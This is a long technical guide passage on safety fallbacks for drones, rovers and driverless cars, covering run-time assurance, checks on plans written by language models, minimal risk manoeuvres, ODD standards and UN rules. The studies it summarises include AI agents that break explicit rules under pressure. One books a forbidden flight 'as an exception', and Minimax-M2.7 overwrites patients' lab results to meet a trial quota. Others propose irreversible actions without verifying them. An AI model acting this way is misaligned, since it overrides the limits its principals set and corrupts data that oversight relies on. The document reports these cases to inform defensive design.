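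The backup may or may not continue the mission. A *recovery* backup only prevents the violation, for example by having a satellite turn its solar panels to the Sun and contact the ground. A *reversionary* backup is a simpler, trusted controller that can finish the mission. Builders should decide which kind they have, because a recovery backup leaves the mission unfinished and somebody has to choose what happens next.

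The switch has to happen while the backup can still work. A predictive safety filter accepts a command only if the robot could then follow a backup trajectory to a safe state. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall checks this every 0.1 seconds. At 10 m/s it travels 1 metre between checks and then needs 10 metres to stop, so it must start braking unless the wall is at least 11 metres away.

#### Testing on the ground and in orbit

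Hobbs and colleagues recommend testing the whole control loop at each stage, so that every command affects the controller's next input. Replaying recorded data can't show this effect. They applied the method to a neural network that steered a small satellite. The satellite had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a required direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

| Stage | What is real | Tests before flight |
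|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | Thousands |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | The flight computer and a twin of the attitude control board | 8 |

The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. In orbit, when the Sun moved close to the required direction, the network turned the sensor away. This satisfied the safety constraint but abandoned the mission goal, much as the ground tests had predicted.

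This is good evidence for the testing method but not for the guardrails (the run-time assurance components), because the neural network itself avoided the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrails' results for a later paper. They also had not yet injected faults, such as a broken sensor, into the hardware tests. A builder who relies on a backup needs those tests, and should start some of them in states where the filter has no solution or the robot is stuck.

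### Reporting a deadlock to the planner

A controller can't repair most deadlocks alone, because its task is to follow the goal or waypoint it has been given. In the architecture that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the lower layers report their progress to the mission planner, which tells the operator whether the mission is still feasible. "Robot stopped" is too little information for this. A useful report would include:

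- whether the optimisation has no solution, or has one but the robot is making no progress
- the requested command and the command that the filter sent
- the constraints that are limiting the robot, and the obstacles or other robots behind them
- how long the problem has lasted, and how long the robot can safely wait

If the optimisation has no solution, the controller should start the backup first and report afterwards. If the robot is safe but stuck, the planner has time to try something else. For the robot at (−1, 0), the planner can set a temporary goal at (−1, 2). The controller then commands (0, 2), which the filter passes unchanged. A straight line from (−1, 2) to the final goal clears the obstacle. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes planners that supply such subgoals, and others that compute several routes round the obstacles and run a separate controller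 on each to find the best.

A deadlock, like a planner's timeout, is therefore weak evidence that a goal is infeasible, so the planner should look for another route before it drops the goal. If it finds none by its deadline, it should send the controller a goal that the robot can still reach safely. If it only restarts the controller with the old goal, the robot will probably get stuck in the same place.

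A system can sometimes report a conflict before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues also ran a "watchdog", a statistical model that uses the neural network's internal activity to predict whether the network will meet its requirements. The satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement about 1,250 seconds into the test, but the watchdog's prediction had begun to fall at about 900 seconds. Nearly six minutes of warning would be enough for a planner to choose another target, although one flight doesn't show how often such a warning would be right.

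## When a language model makes the plan

A language model can turn "photograph the four sites and come back" into a list of flight commands without an engineer having to model the mission. A vision-language model, which also takes images as input, can use the drone's camera images to do this. But *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) notes that search-based planners enforce safety constraints while they build a plan, whereas a language model produces the plan as a sequence and doesn't inherently simulate the states it leads to. A language model nearly always returns a plan, even when a conventional planner would find none and return nothing.

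In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 involved a single task in which no gripper could pick up a ball. The best combinations of model and method, one of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, recognised 4 of the 10 unsolvable tasks. Agents wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

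Of the agent's 33 reports that a task was impossible, 32 were right, so such reports are worth taking seriously. But a plan from the agent is almost no evidence that the task is feasible, because unsolvable tasks made up 20% of all attempts and 19% of those in which the agent reported no problem.

### Instructions that no robot can carry out

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 6,069 instructions, each paired with a photograph from a robotics dataset. A robot should not have carried out any of them as given. Some were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Others named an object that wasn't there, or could have referred to any of several identical objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined or asked for clarification most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so on 16.5%, and Qwen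 3.5 27B on 9.2%. GPT 5.4 declined or asked for clarification less often when given more reasoning effort.

When GPT 5.4 went ahead, it most often picked one of the possible objects. It also worked around restrictions. For example, when told to move something without touching it, it might plan to use another object as a tool.

Much of this seems to depend on whether the prompt presents declining as an option. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy to the prompt on when to abstain, with examples, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 rose from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions, and GPT 5.4 Mini from 15.4% to 88.6%. But the test contains no valid instructions, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. *VLN-NF* (2026) found that robots searching buildings for objects can indeed give up too early when they are given a "not found" action. Yeke and colleagues' test is also weak evidence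 about conflicts like the drone's, because only 50 of its 6,069 instructions were physically infeasible.

Some robot models convert images and instructions directly into movements, without writing a plan first. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight of these models on a simulated arm. The researchers altered valid instructions to make 1,413 invalid ones, which contradicted themselves, referred to missing objects, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. They counted how often each model completed the original task anyway.

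| Model | Completed the task, valid instruction | Completed the original task, invalid instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% |

OpenVLA's low figure in the last column reflects failed attempts rather than caution. To tell the two apart, Hou and colleagues looked at runs in which a model failed under the invalid instruction but had completed the valid version. In OpenVLA's failed runs, the arm still approached the original object 69% as far as it had in the valid run, on average, and its movements were only 37% smaller. The other models reduced their movements even less. Hou and colleagues call this "Failed Persistence", meaning that the robot keeps trying and then fumbles. They used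 versions of the models adapted to these scenes, so the arm may partly have been repeating familiar motions regardless of the instruction.

Telling the models to check the instruction first did not reliably help. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often under invalid instructions, but its success on valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. A builder who wants a robot to refuse needs to give it a separate output for refusal and test it on both valid and invalid instructions.

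Working missions are a good source of tests for whether a language model can detect an infeasible goal. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a program that makes a task infeasible by finding and removing the software tools it depends on. Nine language models tested this way had limited ability to detect infeasibility. The equivalent for a drone would be to close a zone or reduce the battery capacity.

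### When a rule blocks the goal

A model may also recognise the conflict and still break the rule. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) asked an agent to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00, with a strict rule against air travel. The agent searched the trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. It decided to book a flight "as an exception" because the trip was urgent. Without the cues about urgency, it refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

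Across several kinds of task, GPT-4o satisfied 71% of constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 47%. Stating the constraints prominently and repeatedly did not help GPT-4o, which still fell from 68% to 51%. Asking it to criticise its own plan before acting did not help either. When the planning part of the agent did not receive messages about urgency and failed attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop shrank from 22 percentage points to 13, but GPT-4o's shrank only from 17 to 15.

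Jiang and Tang conclude that the agents trade safety for success. This fits GPT-4o, whose success rate rose from 61% to 69% under pressure, but the rate fell for three of the five models. The models are also old now.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models in 40 scenarios, each with a performance target that is hard to reach within the rules. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as "data entry errors" and overwrote them.

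A panel of four models judged each run. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no deliberate violation in 80 runs, though with 40 scenarios its true violation rate could be as high as 8.8%. The violation rate was 21.2% for GPT-5.5, 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The rate fell between older and newer models in five product families and rose in four, so newer models were not reliably better.

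The scenarios involve office and software work, so the percentages don't carry over to robots, but they do show that a constraint in a prompt works as a preference for most models. The clinical trial also shows the risk of letting an agent edit the data that a check relies on. A drone's planning model should therefore have no write access to the map of closed zones, the battery reading or the energy reserve.

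### Checking a plan that a model wrote

The usual remedy is to let the model propose a plan and have a separate program decide whether the system may carry it out. The model has to choose from a fixed list of actions, each with typed inputs, such as a height in metres. *SLoSa* (2026) describes a checker that first simulates the plan to see whether each action's preconditions hold, then tests the safety constraints over the whole course of the plan, and finally tests whether it reaches the goal. Suppose the inspection drone has to photograph A and D and return:

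| Proposed plan | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Photograph A, fly to A, fly home | Precondition violation: the drone is not yet at A |
| Photograph A, C and D, fly home | Safety violation: C is in the closed zone |
| Photograph A, B and D, fly home | Safety violation: the flight uses 110 units of energy and may use only 80 |
| Photograph A, fly home | Goal failure: there is no photograph of D |
| Photograph A and D, fly home | Success: the flight uses 75 units |

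The checker's verdict doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the plan or how urgent the request sounded. But rejecting plans one at a time doesn't prove that a mission is infeasible. If the goal is to photograph A, B and D, the model can propose the sites in six different orders, then add detours, and the checker will reject every plan. The energy certificate described earlier rules them all out at once. A builder should run an infeasibility check as well, and give its result to whoever has to change the mission.

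*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that nearly all the enforcement systems it covered block a forbidden action, log it and continue, or abort the task. One replaces the action with a permitted one. None generates a new sequence of actions that satisfies every constraint and still reaches the goal.

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* uses an inspector that also proposes a corrected plan and saves any newly identified constraints for later tasks. But the inspector is itself a multimodal model, so it can approve an unsafe plan. Its corrections are useful suggestions, but a fixed program should still make the final check.

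### The PEACE drone agent

Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026), in *PEACE*, built such a system for drones that run the PX4 autopilot. Many agents call the language model again after every action, which is slow and gives it more chances to issue a bad command. PEACE normally calls it once per mission:

1. *Describe.* The program collects the drone's state and a list of detected objects with their estimated positions.
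2. *Plan.* The language model receives this information with the user's request and returns its reasoning and an ordered list of typed commands, such as "take off to 5 metres" and "forward 3 metres".
3. *Check.* A safety layer tests every motion command against a permitted range of heights and a geofence around the take-off point. It adjusts a height outside the range to the nearest permitted value, and aborts any command that would cross the geofence.
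4. *Execute.* The program carries out the commands in order. If one fails, it sends the model an updated description and asks for a new plan, up to a fixed number of times.

Uysal and colleagues tried 108 requests in simulation, eight of which asked for something unsafe. They describe the tests as preliminary and give no success rates. Plans were most reliable when the request contained the numbers the commands needed, such as a position to fly to. The model also correctly broke geometric paths into waypoints when the request gave the shape and size. Missions with several dependent steps were more fragile, because an undetected failure in one step could ruin the rest.

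They identify three recurring failures. The model may produce a plan that breaks the command format or a mission rule, an error the program catches. The camera system may miss an object or be unsure of its position, and enough uncertain observations reduce a search to a useless plan. The safety layer may abort a command, as designed, but the mission then fails.

Suppose a user asks the drone to fly 200 metres north, photograph a car and return, but the geofence is at 100 metres. The safety layer correctly aborts the flight north. The remaining commands are now pointless because the drone never reached the car. The program asks the model for a new plan, but no acceptable plan can satisfy the original request. After a few attempts the mission ends. PEACE has no component that works out which smaller mission is feasible.

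If a log records only success and failure, this flight looks the same as one in which the drone got lost. Builders should count correct refusals separately, or they will be tempted to improve the success rate by loosening the geofence. Jiang and Tang avoid this problem by scoring a justified refusal as a success when no compliant plan exists.

Adjusting the height instead of rejecting it can also be dangerous. If a user asks for 40 metres to clear a 35-metre mast and the limit is 30, the drone flies towards the mast at 30 metres. The two checks would also miss both conflicts in the four-site mission, because they don't cover a closed zone inside the geofence or the energy needed for the whole flight.

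### Sixteen missions at a lunar base

In the lunar-base system of Huang and colleagues, when the model proposes an irreversible action with an unverified precondition, the controller withholds the action and works out which measurements would show, with the least effort, whether the precondition holds. If the rover has to move or empty its gripper before it can measure, the controller gives that to the model as a new goal. The controller allows the action if the measurements confirm every precondition.

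The planning model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the rover worked in a physics simulation. Seven of the sixteen missions were routine repairs and deliveries. Six involved an unforeseen complication, such as a failed module or an occupied delivery stand. One had two faults in succession, and two had wrong inventory records. The only irreversible actions were removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo, which locks in place.

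Huang and colleagues compared three rules for acting on unverified information. They named two after earlier planners, and the third, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), is their own rule from the trials described earlier. They ran each rule three times on each of the nine non-routine missions. The hazard figures come from those earlier trials, which used a search program instead of the language model.

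| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action | Trials with a hazardous action | Rover missions completed | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-replanner | Verify every precondition | Verify every precondition | 0% | 25 of 27 | 1,098 s |
| FF-Replan | Go ahead unless a precondition is known to be false | Same | 7% | 24 of 27 | 801 s |
| AKR | Try once on an unverified precondition | Verify every precondition | 0% | 25 of 27 | 991 s |

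Under AKR, a wrong guess about a reversible action wastes only time. If the rover reaches for a spare part and the slot is empty, it loses a few seconds and must then check that assumption before relying on it again. A wrong guess about an irreversible action can damage equipment or lose the cargo.

FF-Replan was faster partly because it skipped checks. In trials where removing a live module needed approval from Earth, FF-Replan removed the module before the reply arrived in 27,999 of 28,000 cases, while AKR never did. Earth would have refused about half of FF-Replan's early removals.

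Verifying everything can leave a rover stuck. Suppose it is holding an unidentified item. It can't read any label until its gripper is empty, but it may not put the item down until it has read a label to verify that the shelf is free. Under the K-replanner rule, 319 trials ended this way. Under AKR, the rover may try the shelf without verifying that it is free, because putting an item down is reversible.

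The language model regularly proposed unsafe steps. In 58 rover runs under AKR, it proposed an irreversible action with an unverified precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The controller withheld all 23, and no run included a hazardous action. FF-Replan carried out all 21 such proposals in its 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. Six of the eight occurred in the nine runs with inserted proposals, so the total overstates how often the model would cause damage by itself. In six of the eight hazardous cases, the rover released cargo onto an occupied stand and the cargo fell to the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up, so withholding such actions protects the mission as well as the equipment.

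Of the ten AKR runs that didn't succeed, five ended because an item had landed where the rover couldn't retrieve it, and one because the rover couldn't confirm that it had finished. The other four ended in a certified hold, three of them after Earth refused permission. In the fourth, the model asked for permission too late, at 723 seconds instead of by 616. Two other runs of that mission asked in time and completed the repair. So a hold can be correct when it happens even though a quicker planner would have avoided it.

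#### Comparison with pre-written procedures

The two baselines represent software that has flown in space. In the first, PLEXIL executes procedures that engineers write in advance. In the second, EUROPA plans within a model that engineers also write in advance, and PLEXIL executes the plan.

| Missions | AKR | PLEXIL | EUROPA with PLEXIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 19 of 21 runs | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
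| Unforeseen complication | 17 of 18 runs | 0 of 6, then 4 of 6 | 0 of 6, then 6 of 6 |
| Two faults in succession | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Wrong records | 5 of 6 runs | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

For the unforeseen complications, the second figures are the results after engineers had diagnosed the problems and revised the software, which took 39 minutes for PLEXIL and 224 minutes for EUROPA. The language model was most valuable where nobody had foreseen the problem. On routine deliveries, the pre-written procedures took about 465 seconds and AKR took about 1,200, so a builder could use procedures for known tasks and call the model only when no procedure applies.

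The mission times leave out the model's response time, because the researchers stopped the clock during each call. In a typical AKR run, the calls took 744 seconds in total. Earth dropped below the horizon 925 seconds into most missions, so with the clock running, more requests for permission would probably have come too late. The safety rule depends on the sensors but not on the model's speed. The sensor error rate measured on the simulated rover was 0.7%. With error rates up to 2%, there were no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials, and at 5% there were two in 1,000.

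### A planner that may refuse the user

Builders can also give a conventional planner rules that outrank the user's task. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call their planner "rebellious". It contains no language model, and it breaks a task down into smaller ones until each is a single action. Before every action, it checks the current state and the predicted next state against a list of directives, such as "stay out of the red zones". Each directive is a yes-or-no test of the state, so the wording of the user's request can't affect the result.

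If an action would violate a directive, one version of the planner stops and waits for a new command. The adaptive version instead chooses, from the other moves that violate no directive, the one that ends nearest the goal, then plans again from there. In the five-drone simulation described earlier, drones running the adaptive version used about half as much energy as drones that ignored the directives.

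A second test used a game in which a user sends a character to collect gold on a map with monsters. Characters that simply obeyed died in more than half the games. The other two versions never died, and the adaptive one collected the most gold. If a monster stood on the gold, the adaptive version abandoned the task.

The adaptive planner looks only one move ahead, so in a dead end it could move back and forth until its energy ran out. For maps where this can happen, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues suggest that the planner consider only moves that begin a complete plan to the goal, and stop if there are none. When two directives conflict, the planner currently chooses between them arbitrarily, so a builder would have to rank them.

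Looking one move ahead can be enough if the directive is well chosen. In the strong wind described earlier, the directive "keep at least 20 units" would let the inspection drone fly on from A to B, but "keep enough energy to get home with 20 units left" would not. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave such numerical directives to future work. They also want later versions to explain each refusal and let the user override it. Letting any user override a refusal suits a game, but only someone with authority over a safety constraint should be able to override it.

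## Stopping safely when the mission cannot continue

A planner that finds no acceptable plan can return nothing, but a car travelling at 25 m/s must still be controlled. Its last resort is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a *minimal risk condition*. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) defines this as a "stable, stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

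*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes German law, which requires an autonomous vehicle to stop safely when it reaches a limit of the system, has a malfunction that impairs driving, or reaches the edge of its defined operating range. Malfunctions are often sudden, but a car can frequently detect that it is approaching the edge of its operating range if its designers have written down where the edge is.

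### Writing down the design domain

ISO 34503, the standard for describing an operational design domain (ODD), arranges the conditions in a hierarchy with three main branches:

- *Scenery elements* have a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A drawbridge belongs here even though it opens and closes.
- *Environmental conditions* include weather, dust and smoke, light, and the quality of the data connection.
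- *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the car itself.

Each branch divides further, for example from weather to rainfall to light rain. A designer who includes an attribute also includes everything below it. If the definition includes rainfall without a limit, the car has to cope with a cloudburst, so the designer of a car that can handle only light rain has to write "less than 2.5 mm per hour". Likewise, including a zone such as a city includes everything inside it unless the designer makes an exception, for example for mobile work zones.

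Some limits depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. If it starts raining while the car is doing 70, the car is outside its domain until it slows to 40. A limit can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

### Monitoring the boundary

While driving, the car compares current conditions with this definition. No single source of information covers all of them, as a few conditions for an invented car show:

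| Condition | How the car checks it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only mapped roads | Map and position | The map is out of date |
| Rain below 2.5 mm/h | Rain sensor here, weather service for the road ahead | The forecast misses a local shower |
| No mobile work zones | Cameras and closure notices | The notice comes late, or the cones are hard to see |
| Working data connection | The radio, with a coverage map for the road ahead | The map omits a dead spot |

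Sensors mostly cover the car's surroundings, while maps and outside data cover the road ahead but may be wrong. When these sources conflict or stop providing data, the car may be unable to determine whether it is still in its domain. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) treats a lack of reliable sensor information as a limit of the domain. This is the right default, because the car would otherwise mistake a failed rain sensor for dry weather.

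ISO 34503 calls for monitoring that predicts the boundary early enough for the car to act. The car can then ask a user to take over if one is ready to drive, switch to a degraded mode such as driving more slowly, or head for a safe stop. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), the equipment that must survive a fault depends on which of these the car has to do. Continuing in a degraded mode requires more working equipment than reaching a stop.

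A car that suddenly cannot continue has fewer options for stopping. Kröger and Brettin's list of reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre includes flash ice, local fog banks and failure of the car's power supply. The car has no time to wait for a better place to stop in any of these cases.

### The latest point to leave for a safe stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the left lane of a freeway with no shoulder. Its map ends 6,000 metres ahead, so its domain ends there too. Exits to parking areas are 2,000 and 4,500 metres ahead. The car needs 2 seconds to confirm the boundary and choose an exit, and up to 40 seconds to find gaps and move across two lanes. It then has to slow to 15 m/s for the exit, braking gently at 2 m/s².

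The latest point at which it can start is

x = x_exit − v(t_decide + t_lanes) − (v² − v_exit²) / 2a,

where x_exit is the distance to the exit, v is the car's speed, v_exit is the speed at which it takes the exit, a is its braking, and the two times are for deciding and for changing lanes. For the second exit,

x = 4,500 − 25 × 42 − (625 − 225) / 4 = 3,350 metres.

The car therefore has to start 2,650 metres before its domain ends. If it allowed only for the decision and braking to a stop, which takes 156 metres, it would continue to about 5,790 metres. It would stay inside its domain but pass the last exit and have to stop in a traffic lane. As with the drone's energy test, checking only the next step does not detect that a safe ending is no longer possible.

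The car also covers distance while it waits for a user to take over. If it gives the user 10 seconds to respond before heading for the exit, the latest point moves back by 250 metres, to 3,100 metres.

The boundary may also move. Suppose the map continues, but heavy rain begins 6,000 metres ahead and is moving towards the car at 10 m/s. The car and the rain approach each other at 35 m/s and meet after 171 seconds, when the car has travelled about 4,290 metres. That is about 200 metres short of the second exit, so the car has to take the first one. A monitor that treated the rain as stationary would wrongly select the second. To take the first exit, the car must start by 850 metres, 34 seconds from now.

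If rain begins without warning, the car must either drive slowly to an exit while outside its domain or stop in a lane where other drivers can barely see it. Designers should decide in advance how far a car may travel outside its domain to reach a better stop, and test the car in those conditions.

### From detection to a standstill

The fallback has five steps.

1. *Detect.* The car establishes that it can't continue driving. Under ISO 23793-1, a temporary stop inside the domain, for example because the weather has changed, is not a minimal risk manoeuvre. The distinction matters because a car that has begun the manoeuvre may not return to normal driving automatically.
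2. *Choose a place.* The car compares the stops it can still reach with the equipment that still works.
3. *Carry out the manoeuvre.* It aims for the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest, so it avoids sudden hard braking and keeps looking for ways to reduce the risk. It may break a traffic rule, for example by stopping in a lane. Collision avoidance runs independently at the same time.
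4. *Signal and hold.* The car stays stationary and shows its status to people inside and outside.
5. *Decide whether to resume.* Somebody has to establish that the cause has gone, or arrange to remove the car.

If the fault disables the driving system, the car can't do any of this. For that case, ISO 23793-1 describes a separate vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop along its path.

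#### Ranking the places

Leaving the road is usually best, followed by the shoulder and then the lane. The faults that cause a stop can also rule out the better places:

| What still works | Best stop available |
|---|---|
| Braking | Straight stop |
| Braking and steering within the lane | In-lane stop |
| Lane changes, with a view of the neighbouring lanes | Shoulder |
| Reliable driving for several more minutes | Parking area or side street |

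China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, sets a similar order of preference. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a car that asks its user to take over and gets no response must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

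A fixed ranking of stopping places doesn't account for how long the car will stand there. In an invented example, stopping in the lane has a risk of 1 point, plus 2 points for every minute until someone moves the car. Crossing to the shoulder with a damaged sensor has a risk of 6 points, plus 0.2 per minute. If help takes two minutes, the lane is safer, at 5 points against 6.4. If it takes half an hour, the shoulder is safer, at 12 points against 61. The risks are equal at just under three minutes. Help on a freeway rarely comes that fast, so the usual preference for the shoulder is right for most faults, but the calculation should include the company's recovery time.

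Kröger and Brettin note that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available and may not be safe. They cite earlier work in which its acceptability depends on how often cars perform the manoeuvre to reach it, how dangerous the resulting position is and how reliably someone resolves the situation. A company can make that resolution more reliable without changing the car's software.

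#### Deciding whether to resume

A stopped car may be able to resume its trip, drive only as far as a better stopping place, or do neither. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, in force in the European Union since 2022, covers the first case. As Kröger and Brettin quote it, a fully automated vehicle may leave its stop only after its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the car resumes.

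Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a car whose fault remains, or for one with a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply. These cases involve harder decisions. For example, a car with one working power supply could probably drive 300 metres to a side street, but if that supply fails on the way, the car may stop somewhere worse.

What happens after a stop should therefore depend on its cause. A car that stopped for fog can check whether the fog has lifted, but a car that stopped because its sensors disagreed can't rely on those sensors to confirm that they are working. Kröger and Brettin also list causes the designers never considered. For those, the car has no test to run, so a person has to find out what happened.

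### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of two parallel texts with different legal effects.

One is a Global Technical Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26. It does not apply to cars directly. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country that has signed the underlying agreement is expected to start a process for bringing some or all of the regulation into national law. A country that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing.

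The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which would let countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect on about 30 January 2027 in the countries that haven't objected. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, published by UN News in June, reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which doesn't match the formal timetable for No. 185.

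#### Users who must take over

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle security company, explains that the UN rules divide automated driving features into two types: ADSF-1 features, which need a "fallback user" to resume driving when the car signals, and ADSF-2 features, which don't. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the user is ready. If no user is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

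Checking that someone is ready involves more than detecting hands on the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the drafts, one test is whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. The proposed guidance divides this area into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the user may need to have looked at one zone or several. Requiring several makes sense for a lane change, because someone who has looked only at the road ahead may miss a motorcycle alongside.

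#### The mitigated risk condition

The rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or where it stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on and perhaps its hazard lights flashing. Possible stopping places include the lane, the shoulder, somewhere off the highway and the nearest parking spot.

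The drafters have struggled to agree on more detail. In April 2026, one proposal recommended leaving out the explanation of these end states because the experts had not fully explored how the two types of feature would differ. The engineering society SAE objected to another draft passage, which implied that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that both types must aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving the domain. SAE's position is more sensible, since a car with no one to take over depends entirely on its own ability to stop safely.

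Manufacturers have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that the draft reporting rules did not require a report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, or when it came into conflict with other road users on the way. A manufacturer could therefore report very few failures while its cars regularly stopped in dangerous places. An operator should record the place and duration of every stop, whether or not the law requires it.

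### Testing the manoeuvre

ISO 23793-1 gives requirements and test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A draft second part covers stopping on the shoulder. One test checks the basic manoeuvre, and another checks what happens when a human takes over partway through.

These tests start after the manoeuvre has begun. The standard does not cover how the car detects a failure and decides to stop, because so many things can trigger a stop and the industry has no agreed way to classify them. A car could therefore pass both tests and still miss the last exit in the freeway example because it began the manoeuvre too late.

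According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring after deployment than on strict pass/fail criteria. For fallback, the draft guidance encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they tested and how many. This approach suits fallback because it has countless possible triggers, but without a standard test, two approved cars may have passed very different tests.

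ISO 34503 adds that tests should cover driving inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. Outside the domain, the car should refuse to start automated driving. In the freeway example, a builder could move the rain closer in steps until the car can no longer reach an exit, then check that it chooses the next best stop. The builder should repeat the test with a sensor missing, a late weather report and no gap in the next lane.

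### When stopping causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before it stopped again, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits, issued that month.

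In its recall report to NHTSA the next month, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side collision, but in this crash the car should have stayed where it was. The usual ranking of stopping places assumes that moving is safe, so a builder should make the car check that it is safe to move before using the ranking. After contact with a person, the car should remain stationary until someone has looked around and under it.

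A stopped car can also harm people by blocking emergency crews, as driverless cars have done. Even stopping on the shoulder can do this. ISO 23793-1 defines the shoulder partly as a place where emergency vehicles can get past congestion. Senate Bill 2807, a Texas law passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially and to provide a plan for how emergency services should deal with them. Such a plan is useful only if a firefighter can get the car moved within seconds. The draft UN guidance suggests that manufacturers could move the car by remote intervention or let the emergency worker drive it.

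In July 2026, cars with flat batteries were stranded in San Francisco. A car without power can't move to a safer place, however well it ranks stopping places. Like the inspection drone, it therefore needs an energy reserve. The reserve should cover the drive to a safe stop and power the car's lights and its connection to the operator while it waits. If the car is stuck in a queue, it should leave for a charger or a parking place while it still has enough charge for the drive and the wait.

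Cars that share a weakness may all stop at once, as they did in the city's blackout in December 2025 (covered in a later section). Fifty cars stopped on the same shoulder can close a road, even though one would be only a minor obstruction. A fleet's planner should therefore limit how many cars may use each stopping place.

### A freeway closure that was not on the map

In November 2026, several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. By the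 end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

A construction closure is a no-go zone that may exist for only one night. ISO 34503 classifies it as a mobile work zone, and a designer can exclude such zones from the car's operating domain in one line. But the exclusion has no effect unless the car recognises the zone. If the planner has no data about the closure, it will route the car through the zone, and that route will pass every check against the map.

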